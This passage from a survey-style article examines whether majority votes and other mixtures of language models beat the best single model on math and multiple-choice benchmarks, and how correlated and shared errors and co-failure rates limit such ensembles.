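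Random sampling adds more noise. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B scoring anywhere from 30% to 70% in repeated runs on AIME 2025. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods, concludes that a three-point gain from one run is usually noise. A vote over many samples varies less between runs than a single answer does, and researchers can average over repeated runs of both systems. But more runs only make the measurement on the same thirty questions more exact, and cannot show that the lead would hold on next year's thirty. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest detectable difference beforehand to decide whether the test is worth running.

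Pooling several years or contests gives more questions, but older problems may have been in the models' training data. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers*, some models can complete half of the AIME 2024 problem statements from memory but fail on tests released after their training ended.

### ModelSwitch: asking a second model when the first is inconsistent

One of the clearest wins over the best member's own self-consistency comes from Chen, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?*, a paper at the AAAI conference. Their method, ModelSwitch, works as follows:

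1. Put the models in order, strongest first, and divide the total number of samples equally among them.
2. Draw the first model's share. If all its answers agree, return that answer and stop.
3. If they don't, keep them and move on to the next model, which gets the same test.
4. Once the last model has answered, count all the answers in a weighted vote.

The rule relies on a link between consistency and accuracy. Chen and colleagues drew 16 answers per question from each of six models and measured the spread of the answers by their entropy $H$, which is zero when all answers agree and grows as they scatter. Lower entropy went with higher accuracy on two mathematics tests, with correlations between 0.6 and 1.0 in magnitude. When all 16 answers to a question were identical, they were sometimes wrong but far more often right.

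The final vote uses the same signal. Each answer counts in proportion to a weight for the model's general performance, multiplied by a weight for its consistency on this question. With $k$ samples from the model, the consistency weight is

$$w=\frac1k+\left(1-\frac1k\right)\left(1-\frac{H}{H_{\max}}\right),$$

which is 1 for a unanimous model and $1/k$ for one whose answers are as scattered as possible. In their example, three models give five answers each. One gives A three times and B twice, another gives B three times and A twice, and the last gives C five times. A plain count is a three-way tie at five votes each. The consistency weights break it in favour of C.

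With two models, stopping early does not change the result of a plain count. If the first model gives the same answer all eight times, eight answers from the second can at most tie, and ties go to the first model.

The main experiment used GPT-4o mini from OpenAI and Gemini 1.5 Flash from Google, with a budget of 16 samples. On MathBench, a collection of mathematics questions at several levels, one sample from Gemini scored 72.7% and ModelSwitch scored 79.7%. Self-consistency with 16 Gemini samples scored 75.3%, so 2.6 of the seven points came from drawing more answers and 4.4 from mixing the models and weighting their votes. Self-consistency with 16 samples raised GPT-4o mini's score only from 71.7% to 72.7%. ModelSwitch also beat self-consistency with the better model on the other five benchmarks, though Chen and colleagues report no paired statistical test for these leads.

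The mixture also used fewer samples than its budget allowed. It averaged 10.5 per question on MathBench, 9.2 on GSM8K and 13.4 on MMLU-Pro, and it saved 34% over all six tests. The first model always draws eight samples, and the second draws eight more only if the first is not unanimous. These averages therefore imply that the first model was unanimous on about 69% of the MathBench questions, 85% of the GSM8K questions and a third of the MMLU-Pro questions, so the saving is largest on easy tests. Questions that need both models take longer, because the second cannot start until the first has finished.

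The paper's best-known result, a 10.2-point lead on MMLU-Pro, uses a weaker baseline. A mixture of three models, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku as the third, scored 63.2% with up to 15 samples, while the best single model scored 53% with only one. ModelSwitch did use its samples better than several debate methods with the same budget, all of which scored below 53%.

Chen and colleagues also compared small models with larger ones. With seven samples, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B together reached 69% on MathBench, about the same as one sample from Llama-3.1-70B (68.7%). This is close to a fair comparison with a stronger model outside the mixture. The computation needed to generate a token grows roughly in line with a model's parameter count, so if the solutions are equally long, seven from the small models take slightly less computation than one from the 70-billion-parameter model. With 48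 samples, the small pair reached 75%, more than the 73.7% that Gemma alone reached with 512.

The mixture still beat the best single model when a reward model, Qwen2.5-MATH-RM-72B, chose the answer instead of a vote. With 16 samples on MathBench, the mixture scored 84% and the best single model 81.3%. This suggests that the second model contributed correct answers that the first rarely found, as well as spreading the wrong votes across different answers.

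All of these models date from 2024, and none of them writes the long chains of reasoning that current models do. The result shows that a mixture can beat its best member when both use the same number of samples, but not how often this happens with current models.

### SLM-MUX: keeping the most consistent model's answer

*SLM-MUX* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses consistency to choose one model's answer instead of adding votes across models. Each model answers the question several times, and its most common answer becomes its candidate. The share of its samples that match the candidate is its confidence score. The method returns the candidate with the highest score, and if two models tie, it uses the candidate from the model that did better on a separate validation set. If one model gives 33 in all three of its samples and two other models each give 29 in two of theirs, SLM-MUX returns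 33, even though 29 has four votes in total and 33 has three.

The abstract reports gains of up to 13.4 points on MATH, 8.8 on GPQA and 7.0 on GSM8K. Those are leads over other ways of combining the same models, namely debate, fusion of the answers by another model, and checking by several models. These methods often did worse than the best member alone, which makes them an easy target. The full results, for Mixtral 8×7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B with three samples each, look different:

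| System | MATH | GPQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest other combination method | 48.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| Best member, one sample | 56.8% | 38.9% | 84.2% |
| Best member, self-consistency | 58.0% | 42.4% | 86.8% |
| SLM-MUX | 61.8% | 42.1% | 87.8% |

SLM-MUX beats self-consistency with the best member model by 3.8 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K, and trails it by 0.3 on GPQA. The standard errors for self-consistency are 2.2, 1.5 and 3.5 points respectively, so only the lead on MATH is much larger than the standard error, and even that lead isn't decisive.

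Wang and colleagues then used 500 validation questions to search five small models for groups whose members solve different questions. The search penalizes cases in which one model is consistently wrong while another is right, because the wrong model can then override the correct one. For MATH, it picked Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B, which together scored 80.0% on the test questions, against 75.5% for the better of the two. The pairs chosen for GPQA and GSM8K gained 4.4 and 4.3 points. The pairs were chosen on questions separate from the test, so the selection did not inflate these scores, but the baseline is again the better model's ordinary accuracy, without majority voting over its own answers.

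The team also compared the pairs with Qwen2.5 72B, a much larger model outside the pool. The pairs scored 81.9% on MATH, 49.9% on GPQA and 93.7% on GSM8K, while the larger model scored 82.3%, 44.9% and 90.4%. The pairs won on GPQA and GSM8K, but they had two advantages. The team tried two to nine samples per model and kept the best test result. The pairs could also use more computation, since nine samples from each of two models totaling 31 billion parameters take nearly four times the computation of one equally long answer from the 72-billion-parameter model.

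With enough samples, a plain vote across models did almost as well as SLM-MUX's special rule, at least on mathematics. Wang and colleagues ran a plain vote over all the answers from the same models, a method called Agent Forest. With two samples per model, SLM-MUX led Agent Forest by 4.5 points on MATH, probably in part because four votes often tie. With the best number of samples for each method, the lead on MATH shrank to 0.3 points (79.5% against 79.2%). It was 1.2 points on GPQA and 2.2 on GSM8K.

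### DASE: mixed open-weight models on AIME

Medina (2026), in *Adaptive Consensus in LLM Ensembles via Sequential Evidence Accumulation*, tested mixtures of newer open-weight models on a much larger set of AIME problems. His system, DASE, combines voting with debate. It makes five calls in each round, for example three to GPT-OSS-120B and two to Qwen3-Next-80B. The models work separately in the first round. In later rounds, each call also receives the previous round's final answers, without the reasoning, and an instruction to look for errors. DASE keeps a running score that rises when the answers agree and falls when they are split. It returns the current leading answer if the score reaches an upper limit, or the most frequent answer from all rounds so far if the score reaches a lower limit.

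On 261 AIME problems from 2010 to 2023, this mixture averaged 84.5% over three runs. Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary Anthropic model, scored the same with a single call per problem. The open-weight mixture thus matched a stronger single model to within the margin of error, about five points either way (McNemar's test, $p=1.0$).

They took much longer to do it. On a slightly larger set of 300 problems, DASE averaged 134 seconds per problem and Opus averaged 22. Medina also notes that cheaper single models do better than either, citing a leaderboard on which xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast scores about 94% on AIME at roughly half a cent per question. The mixture therefore loses to the baseline of a stronger model at equal cost, and Medina doesn't claim otherwise. He values DASE more for showing which answers to trust. In a typical run, the models reached agreement on 118 of the problems and were right on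 98.3% of those. The answers stayed split on most of the remaining problems, where accuracy was 72.8%.

The comparison with Opus does not show whether GPT-OSS-120B would have scored as well alone with the same number of calls. A pilot on 100 problems, using a weaker mixture of Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 3.3 70B, comes closer to answering this. DASE scored 86%, while self-consistency levelled off at 80% with 70 samples. Against a self-consistency control stopped at the same round, DASE gained nine problems and lost none ($p=0.004$). Mixing the models without sharing answers, or sharing answers within one model, gained much less than doing both, so the pilot's result is not evidence for a pure vote. Medina also used the pilot to choose some of the settings, which may have raised its scores.

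Any of the models may also have seen the test problems in training. Medina left out the years after 2023 to control for this, but the older problems that remain have been public for longer.

### Tests with newer reasoning models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) reports one of the largest leads for a mixture. A vote over one answer each from Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 scored 70.0% on AIME 2024, while 32 samples from Qwen3-235B alone scored 43.3%. That is a difference of eight questions out of thirty, which is statistically significant if Qwen3-235B correctly answered no more than two questions that the mixture got wrong. But the paper doesn't show that Qwen3-235B was the best of the four, and removing it from the panel raised the score to 77%. The result shows that a vote can beat a weaker member by a wide margin, even when that member gets eight times as many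 samples.

Liu also compared mixing with resampling at equal numbers of answers, averaging the resampling results over all four models. On AIME 2024, the mixture led by 12.5 to 16.7 points, depending on the number of answers. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, where the four models were about equally good, the difference ranged from −0.8 to +3.6 points. Using the average member as the baseline, rather than the best one, helps the mixture most when the members are unequal. Liu acknowledges that the vote does not beat the strongest member of a very unequal panel, but argues that it is still useful because a user often doesn't know which member is strongest, as in Kim's held-out comparison.

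Two other tests compared a mixture with single models under the same procedure, and both favoured the mixture. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) merges the steps of twelve written solutions into one graph and picks the best-supported answer. Over seven datasets combined, twelve solutions from four different models did better than twelve from any one of them, and the lead was significant over two of the four, Qwen-3-8B and OLMo-3-7B. In *Mixture-of-Models* (2026), a mixed group that discussed AIME 2025 problems over several rounds did better than its best member working alone for the same number of rounds. Neither method is a plain vote. Komiyama and colleagues also report gains from mixing reasoning models, using optimized weights.

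The strictest recent comparison is less favourable. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, used 150 problems, thirty from each of five contests held in 2025 and 2026, including AIME 2026. Their three open-weight reasoning models scored as follows with self-consistency:

| Model | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.0% | 81.3% |
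| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 84.0% | 84.2% |

Ma and Zhang combine two models by starting with the answer that wins a vote over 16 samples from one model. They replace that answer only if at least five of eight samples from the other model agree on a different one. They also tried requiring six, seven or all eight. Because the rule favors the first model's answer, it can return a different answer from a vote that pools all 24 samples.

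The best result came from starting with GPT-OSS-20B and letting Qwen3-30B overrule it with five votes out of eight. This raised the score from GPT-OSS-20B's 81.3% to 86.0%, but that was only 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B's own 16-sample vote (95% confidence interval −0.7 to +4.4). With the roles reversed, the lead over Qwen3-30B was between zero and 0.9 points. Combinations with the 8-billion-parameter model did no better. When Qwen3-30B overruled that model, the pair scored lower at every threshold than Qwen3-30B did alone with just the eight samples used for overruling.

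Ma and Zhang conclude that they have not shown any of their combinations to be better than the stronger model alone, though with 150 problems they cannot rule out a gain of a few points. But the combination needed 24 samples per question, and eight samples from Qwen3-30B alone came within two points of the best score.

### What the wins have in common

In the clearest wins, the models are close in accuracy. Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini were one point apart on MathBench with a single sample. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B were three points apart with 16 samples, and were the only pair in Ma and Zhang's test to beat its stronger member by more than one point. Adding a model 12 to 15 points weaker gained almost nothing in that test. ModelSwitch is an exception on MMLU-Pro, where it beat the better model's self-consistency even though the two models were more than ten points apart. Its weights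 for consistency and general performance may explain this, because they reduce the influence of a weaker or less certain model.

The members of a mixture need more than similar accuracy to beat the best single model, as Liu's small differences on AIME 2025 and GPQA show. They also have to get different questions right, and the best member has to get enough questions wrong for this to matter. On MathBench, Gemini's own vote got a quarter of the questions wrong, and in the SLM-MUX experiment on MATH, the best member's vote got 42% wrong. On GSM8K, where self-consistency was already right 87% of the time, the same mixture gained one point.

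Most of the winning methods also do more than count one answer per model. ModelSwitch and SLM-MUX draw several samples from each model and use the agreement among them to estimate the model's reliability. Both also need an earlier measure of which model is stronger. DASE lets the models react to each other's answers. In the SLM-MUX experiments, the plain vote nearly caught up with SLM-MUX on MATH once it had enough samples, so the additions to plain voting may matter mainly when samples are few.

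In these mathematics tests, the leads over the best member's self-consistency are mostly 1 to 4.5 points, and the larger leads come from models released in 2024 or earlier. None of the wins comes from a comparison in which both methods used the same number of tokens or cost the same. ModelSwitch comes closest because it drew a third fewer samples than the baseline it beat, but its two models had different prices.

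## How often different models make the same mistake

Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters err independently, but language models are wrong on the same questions far more often than they would be by chance, even when different companies built them. This harms a vote more when the models also give the same wrong answer, which is less common on some mathematics tests than on multiple-choice tests.

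### Wrong together, or wrong in the same way

Error correlation measures how much more often two models are wrong on the same questions than independent errors would produce. If the models are wrong on shares $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the questions, and both are wrong on a share $e_{12}$, it is

$$\varphi=\frac{e_{12}-e_1e_2}{\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}}.$$

The correlation between two models' errors is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models fail on exactly the same questions. If each model is wrong on 40 questions out of 100, independent errors would overlap on about 16. If they overlap on 28 instead, the correlation is $(0.28-0.16)/(0.4\times0.6)=0.12/0.24=0.5$.

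Error correlation doesn't depend on which wrong answers the models give. In the AIME problem with the three logarithms, a model that answers 29 and a model that answers 35 are both wrong, which raises their error correlation, but their votes go to different answers. A separate measure, agreement when both are wrong, is the share of joint errors in which the two models give the same wrong answer.

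Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show how joint failure and agreement combine. In the example, at least one of the two models is wrong on 52 questions, and both are wrong on 28 of these, or 54%. If they give the same wrong answer on 14 of the 28, they agree on 50% of the questions they both get wrong. Multiplying the two percentages gives 27%, the share of the 52 questions on which both models make the same mistake.

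An agreement rate means little without a baseline. Two models that pick at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question agree one time in three. But wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If one attracts 80% of errors and the other two 10% each, two models that choose independently agree 66% of the time. Tieman and Markou therefore estimate a baseline for each question from the other 36 of their 38 models, which shows whether a pair agrees more than models usually do. The raw rate is more useful for predicting the result of a vote, because a tempting wrong answer gets votes whatever makes it tempting.

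### How much of the correlation is difficulty

Errors can be correlated simply because some questions are harder than others. For this reason, repeated samples from one model, though independent on any given question, are strongly correlated across a test. If the model is right on question $q$ with probability $p_q$, and these probabilities have mean $\mu$, the correlation between two of its samples is

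$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_q)}{\mu(1-\mu)}.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half has a correlation of $0.09/0.24$, or about 0.38, between its own samples. Two different models with these probabilities on the same questions would have the same correlation with each other.

Liu measured error correlations on five tests. The average correlation was 0.68 between samples of the same model, 0.52 between Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.47 between models from four different developers. The correlation between models from different developers was a little under a third lower than between samples of the same model.

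Samples are independent only if each one gets its own random numbers. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between a model's errors on different questions in twelve runs with separate random seeds. When all the questions in one pass through the test shared a seed, groups of questions came out right or wrong together. That link came from the test software, not from what the model knew.

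It is harder to say how much of the correlation between different models' mistakes goes beyond question difficulty, because the answer depends on how difficulty is measured. Ali estimated difficulty from the models' own results, using 24 models' answers to 500 multiple-choice questions and assigning one skill level to each model and one difficulty to each question. The largest pattern this left unexplained was a preference for certain answer letters. It depended mainly on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose A in 81% of its replies. Ali then moved the options through all four positions and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right every time. Only marginal correlation beyond difficulty remained, and it seemed to depend on a few models, including two pairs of near-duplicates.

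The models may still share mistakes often. A question that misleads every model into the same wrong answer counts as difficult in Ali's analysis, and it is also the worst case for a vote. Separating difficulty from shared error helps explain why models fail together, but it doesn't change the result of the vote, which is wrong in both cases.

### The effective number of votes

A formula from survey statistics converts error correlation into an effective number of votes. Suppose that $N$ voters all have the same error variance $\sigma^2$ and that every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is

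$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\bigl(1+(N-1)\rho\bigr).$$

An average of $n$ independent voters would have variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}.$$

Nine voters with a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$ count as $9/3.4$, or about 2.6 independent ones. Each added voter helps less than the last, because the effective number cannot exceed $1/\rho$.

| Correlation | 3 voters | 9 voters | 32 voters | Limit |
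|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.8 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |

The formula gives the variance of an average, which does not determine the accuracy of a vote. Consider two tests with two-option questions. On the first, every voter is right 95% of the time on half the questions and 55% of the time on the rest. On the second, every voter is right 85% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 35% of the time on the rest. On both tests, a single voter scores 75% and the correlation between voters' errors is 0.21, so nine voters count as 3.3 independent ones. But a very large vote would score 100% on the first test and 80% on the second, because only the second has questions that most voters get wrong. The formula also treats all wrong answers alike, whether the votes are scattered over many numbers or concentrated on one.

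Different definitions of "effective" can also give very different numbers for the same group. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 models label sentences that many people had already labelled. By the formula above, the 32 models counted as about two votes (1.97 to 2.23 on three tasks). The count was 2.3 to 3.8 when defined as the number of human labels that would reproduce the full spread of human opinion as well as the models did, and 4.2 to 6.5 when based on how varied the models' deviations were.

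### Measurements with a fixed list of answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models using the published answers to multiple-choice questions behind two leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions.

| Leaderboard | Average agreement when both models are wrong | Agreement if wrong options were picked at random |
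|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, as did 97.5% of the pairs on Helm. Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs agreed most. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points on Helm. Accuracy mattered much more on Helm, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers an estimated 13.5 points more often than two average models.

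This makes voting less useful, since accurate models are the ones a user would most want to combine. Part of the effect may come from the questions, though. Strong models get few easy questions wrong, so their errors include a larger share of trick questions and questions with a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, two models that give the same answer and are marked wrong may both be right.

Models from different companies are not necessarily different, either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

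Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) found even more agreement in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 305 four-option questions to 15 models, and the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, about 14 points above the vote's score, and this gap is the vote's selection loss. The researchers concluded that majority voting does not help because the models fail together.

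The 87% figure has no chance baseline, and chance alone can produce a high figure when few models are wrong. If three models are wrong and each chooses at random among three wrong options, the most popular option gets 63% of their votes on average. *FinExam-10K* (2026), a test built from finance exams, does include a chance baseline. On 369 hard questions, the most popular wrong option typically got 92% of the wrong votes, compared with 61% expected by chance. Shared wrong answers are therefore common on that test even after allowing for chance, and the same is probably true of the Colombian questions.

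The vote on Colombian law also scored almost ten points above the 15 models' average of 74.6%, because voting cancelled some of their errors. It scored below the best model partly because the models' scores varied so widely, from 57.7% to 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as 2.2 independent votes. Their majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single model scored 71.8%. On two similar tasks, the best model beat the vote by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

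For the simulation, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much the people had disagreed. At each level, Kohli counted how often each model gave each label, then drew votes independently at those rates. The simulated majority scored about 94%, 22 points higher than the real one. Difficulty explained only 6.8% of this gap with three levels and 13.5% with ten.

The gap does not measure flaws peculiar to the models. The simulation assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every item with the same difficulty level and correct label, but human disagreement is only a rough guide to what models find hard. Nine samples from a single model would probably fall well short of the simulation too, even though they are independent on each item. Kohli also drew ten human labels per item independently from the pool of annotators, and these counted as only 4.0 to 5.8 votes.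 Differences between items can therefore halve the effective number without any shared flaw. The models still did clearly worse than the people, at 2.2 to 2.5 votes on the three tasks.

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and in about half of those errors they answered "contradiction". Some of the shared errors may reflect a different understanding of the labels, as the models may apply "contradiction" more readily than the annotators did.

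As on Helm, sharing a developer made little difference in Kohli's test. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

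Shared knowledge cannot be the only reason that models agree. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and made them choose A, B, C or D after each one. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still had a Cohen's kappa as high as 0.35. This measure corrects for the agreement expected from each model's overall letter preferences, so something in the strings must have pushed both models towards the same letter. The same effect may explain some of the agreement when models guess on multiple-choice questions, but the experiment provides little evidence about problems where models calculate a numerical answer.

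The same team also pooled 25 answers from each of the five models on four sets of yes/no questions. No way of combining the answers was consistently better than a single sample. Yes/no questions are in one respect the least favourable setting for a plurality vote, because all the wrong votes go to the same answer, though the paper describes them as the most favourable for this kind of voting.

### Do wrong answers scatter in mathematics?

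*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that if no wrong answer ever gets more than one third of the wrong votes, then any answer with more than one third of all the votes must be correct. The same holds for any other fraction $1/L$. AIME has a thousand possible answers, so wrong votes can scatter widely.

However, models are wrong on the same mathematics problems about as often as they are wrong on the same questions in other subjects. Liu found that the correlation between errors by models from different developers was 0.47 on MATH-500 and 0.46 on GPQA. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a set of 500 everyday calculation tasks, found a correlation of 0.65 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. How often the wrong answers match varies more between tests.

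In the table below, the first two columns of results come from Liu's group of four models from different developers. The last column gives the chance that two wrong answers from the same model to the same question are identical. Its figures come from *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, which sampled two sizes of Qwen3 with and without a reasoning chain.

| Test | Error correlation between developers | All four models give the same wrong answer | Two wrong answers from one model match |
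|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.48 | 1.4% | not tested |
| MATH-500 | 0.47 | 0.4% | 30–51% |
| AIME | 0.41 (2024), 0.56 (2025) | 0% | 10–26% |
| GPQA | 0.46 | 3.0% | 61–77% |
| MMLU-Pro | not given | 14.3% | 59–77% |

Liu explains how similar correlations can have such different consequences. In his model, each question has its own probability $p$ that a member is right. A member that is wrong gives the most tempting wrong answer with probability $s$. The chance that all $M$ members give that answer is

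$$s^M\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^M\bigr].$$

Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.5. By Liu's formula, all four are wrong on 19% of questions, compared with 2.6% if their errors were independent. If wrong models always give the same answer, all four agree on a wrong answer on 19% of questions. If each model, when wrong, gives the tempting wrong answer only half the time, that figure drops to 1.2%.

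The clearest evidence in Liu's data that wrong answers scatter comes from AIME 2025, where the vote was wrong on 17 of the 30 problems but the four models never all gave the same wrong answer. The low figure for MATH-500 is weaker evidence because the vote was right on 95.6% of the problems, which left few chances for a unanimous error.

Models can give the same wrong answer even when a question is free-form. All six GPQA questions on which Liu's four models were unanimously marked wrong had free-form answers. Two were grading mistakes, and in the other four the models shared a convention or an assumption. In one, all four models gave an energy of 1900 kilojoules per mole when the reference answer was 11.44 kilojoules per gram. In another, they all calculated that a particle in an accelerator makes 2500 revolutions instead of 3536. They got the same number because they set up the problem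 the same way, since arithmetic errors would probably have produced four different numbers.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tested models on 256 math problems, 128 from MATH and 128 from AIME, with 200 samples per problem. When a model's most common answer to a MATH problem was wrong, that answer made up 65–87% of its wrong answers, depending on the model. On AIME, the range was 20–63%. When several models got a MATH problem wrong, they settled on the same wrong answer 53% of the time.

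That last figure is close to what Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice tests, although the two teams counted agreement slightly differently. Two random numbers almost never match, so the agreement probably comes from common mistakes, like leaving out the halving in the logarithm problem, rather than from random guessing. The assumption that wrong answers scatter therefore holds fairly well for AIME but much less well for the easier MATH problems.

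Scattered errors explain the success of plain majority voting in mathematics better than verifiers, programs that check answers and discard wrong ones. The paper attributes the success to verifiers, but a plain majority vote doesn't use them. Scattered errors are also consistent with the difference between AIME and the yes/no questions.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar contrast within a single model. On GPQA, an average of 89% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed with its most common answer, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. On AIME, the most common answer was right only 17% of the time, but only 46% of the samples agreed with it. A user could at least see from the split votes that the AIME answers were unreliable, while on GPQA the model was often wrong even when its samples nearly all agreed.

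Most of these measurements on mathematics involve models that are no longer at the frontier, and reasoning may make wrong answers less scattered. In the Qwen3 experiment, reasoning made wrong answers match more often on every test and at both model sizes. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong answers match rose from 14% to 26% on AIME and from 38% to 51% on MATH-500. The increase was almost as large on problems that both the reasoning and non-reasoning versions got wrong, so it was not only because the reasoning version had harder problems left to get wrong. But these matches are between answers from the same model, and two different reasoning models could still each repeat a different wrong answer.

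Some pairs of models share fewer wrong answers than others. Tieman and Markou compared how their 38 models write, using open-ended prompts unrelated to the tests. They measured how much a compression program could shorten two models' responses together, after correcting for length and for which characters the responses contained. Pairs with less shared structure in their writing gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten tests, including GSM8K and AIME. The link was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning.

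## Questions that every model gets wrong

A majority vote cannot correctly answer a question that every model gets wrong. The share of such questions, called the co-failure rate, therefore limits how accurate a vote can be. In *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win*, Josef Chen (2026) measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. The first version of the study, from June 2026, gave a rate of 5.2% on MATH-500. In September, Chen reported that evaluation faults had caused all of these shared failures and corrected the rate to zero.

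### The largest possible gain

Let $\beta$ be the co-failure rate. A majority vote always returns an answer that some member gave, and so does a router, which picks one model for each question. When every member is wrong, both are wrong too, so their accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$. If the best member has accuracy $A^*$, the largest possible gain over it is

$$G=(1-\beta)-A^*=(1-A^*)-\beta,$$

the best member's error rate minus the co-failure rate. This is the share of questions that the best member gets wrong and some other member gets right. To gain the full amount, a rule would have to find the right answer to all of these questions and keep every right answer that the best member gave.

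Chen's two sets of MATH-500 results divide the 330 questions that all 67 models answered as follows:

| Grading | Best model right | Best model wrong, another right | All models wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 276 (83.6%) | 37 (11.2%) | 17 (5.2%) |
| After the audit | 326 (98.8%) | 4 (1.2%) | 0 |

By the June figures, combining the models could add up to 11.2 points to the best model's score. The audit raised the highest score that combining them could reach from 94.8% to 100%, but it raised the best model's score even more, which left at most 1.2 points to gain. Even a perfect rule for combining answers could correct only four of the best model's errors, and a significant result on McNemar's test requires at least six corrections if there are no new errors.

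Real votes often gain far less than this limit allows. Kohli's nine models were all wrong on 5.1% of the items, and the best of them scored 71.8%, so a rule that picked the right answer whenever any model had it would have gained 23.1 points. The majority vote gained 0.2. On the Colombian law questions, the possible gain was 7.9 points, but the vote lost 6.2. In both cases, at least one model usually had the right answer, but the vote often failed to choose it.

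Adding a model never raises the co-failure rate, and it lowers the rate if the new model is right where all the others were wrong. A rate measured on 67 models is therefore too low for a vote among three or four of them. Lucky guesses widen this gap on multiple-choice tests. Three models that guess independently among four options are all wrong 42% of the time, while 52 such models are all wrong about once in three million questions. In June, Chen looked at 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA-Diamond and found none that all 52 models tested got wrong. With that many models, the result is weak evidence that a vote could find the right answer.

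### Why pairwise correlation does not determine the co-failure rate

For two models, the error rates and the error correlation determine the co-failure rate exactly. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

$$\beta=e_1e_2+\varphi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)},$$

where $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the error rates and $\varphi$ is the correlation. If the models are wrong 10% and 5% of the time, $\beta$ is 0.5% when their errors are independent and can never exceed 5%, the lower of the two error rates.

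The product $e_1e_2$ doesn't depend on the correlation, so choosing less correlated models may help only a little. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models both accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

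With three or more models, the pairwise figures no longer determine $\beta$, as two invented tests illustrate. On test A, a shared cause, which statisticians call a common shock, makes every model fail on 5% of the questions, and each model fails independently on 10% of the rest. Test B has no common shock. Each model fails independently 41% of the time on a harder 35% of the questions and never on the others. On both tests, every model is wrong on 14.5% of the questions and every pair has an error correlation of 0.31.

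| Number of models | All wrong on test A | All wrong on test B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 5.0% | 0.005% |

More models soon find a right answer to nearly every question on test B, but on test A they can never get below 5%.

A low co-failure rate doesn't guarantee a good vote. Chen's proof uses three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. These error rates and correlations fit two patterns, shown here with four questions that each have two possible answers. In one pattern, all three models are right on one question and exactly two are wrong on each of the others, so the co-failure rate is zero but the majority vote gets only one question right. In the other, all three are wrong on one question and exactly one is wrong on each of the others, so the co-failure rate is 25% but the vote gets three right.

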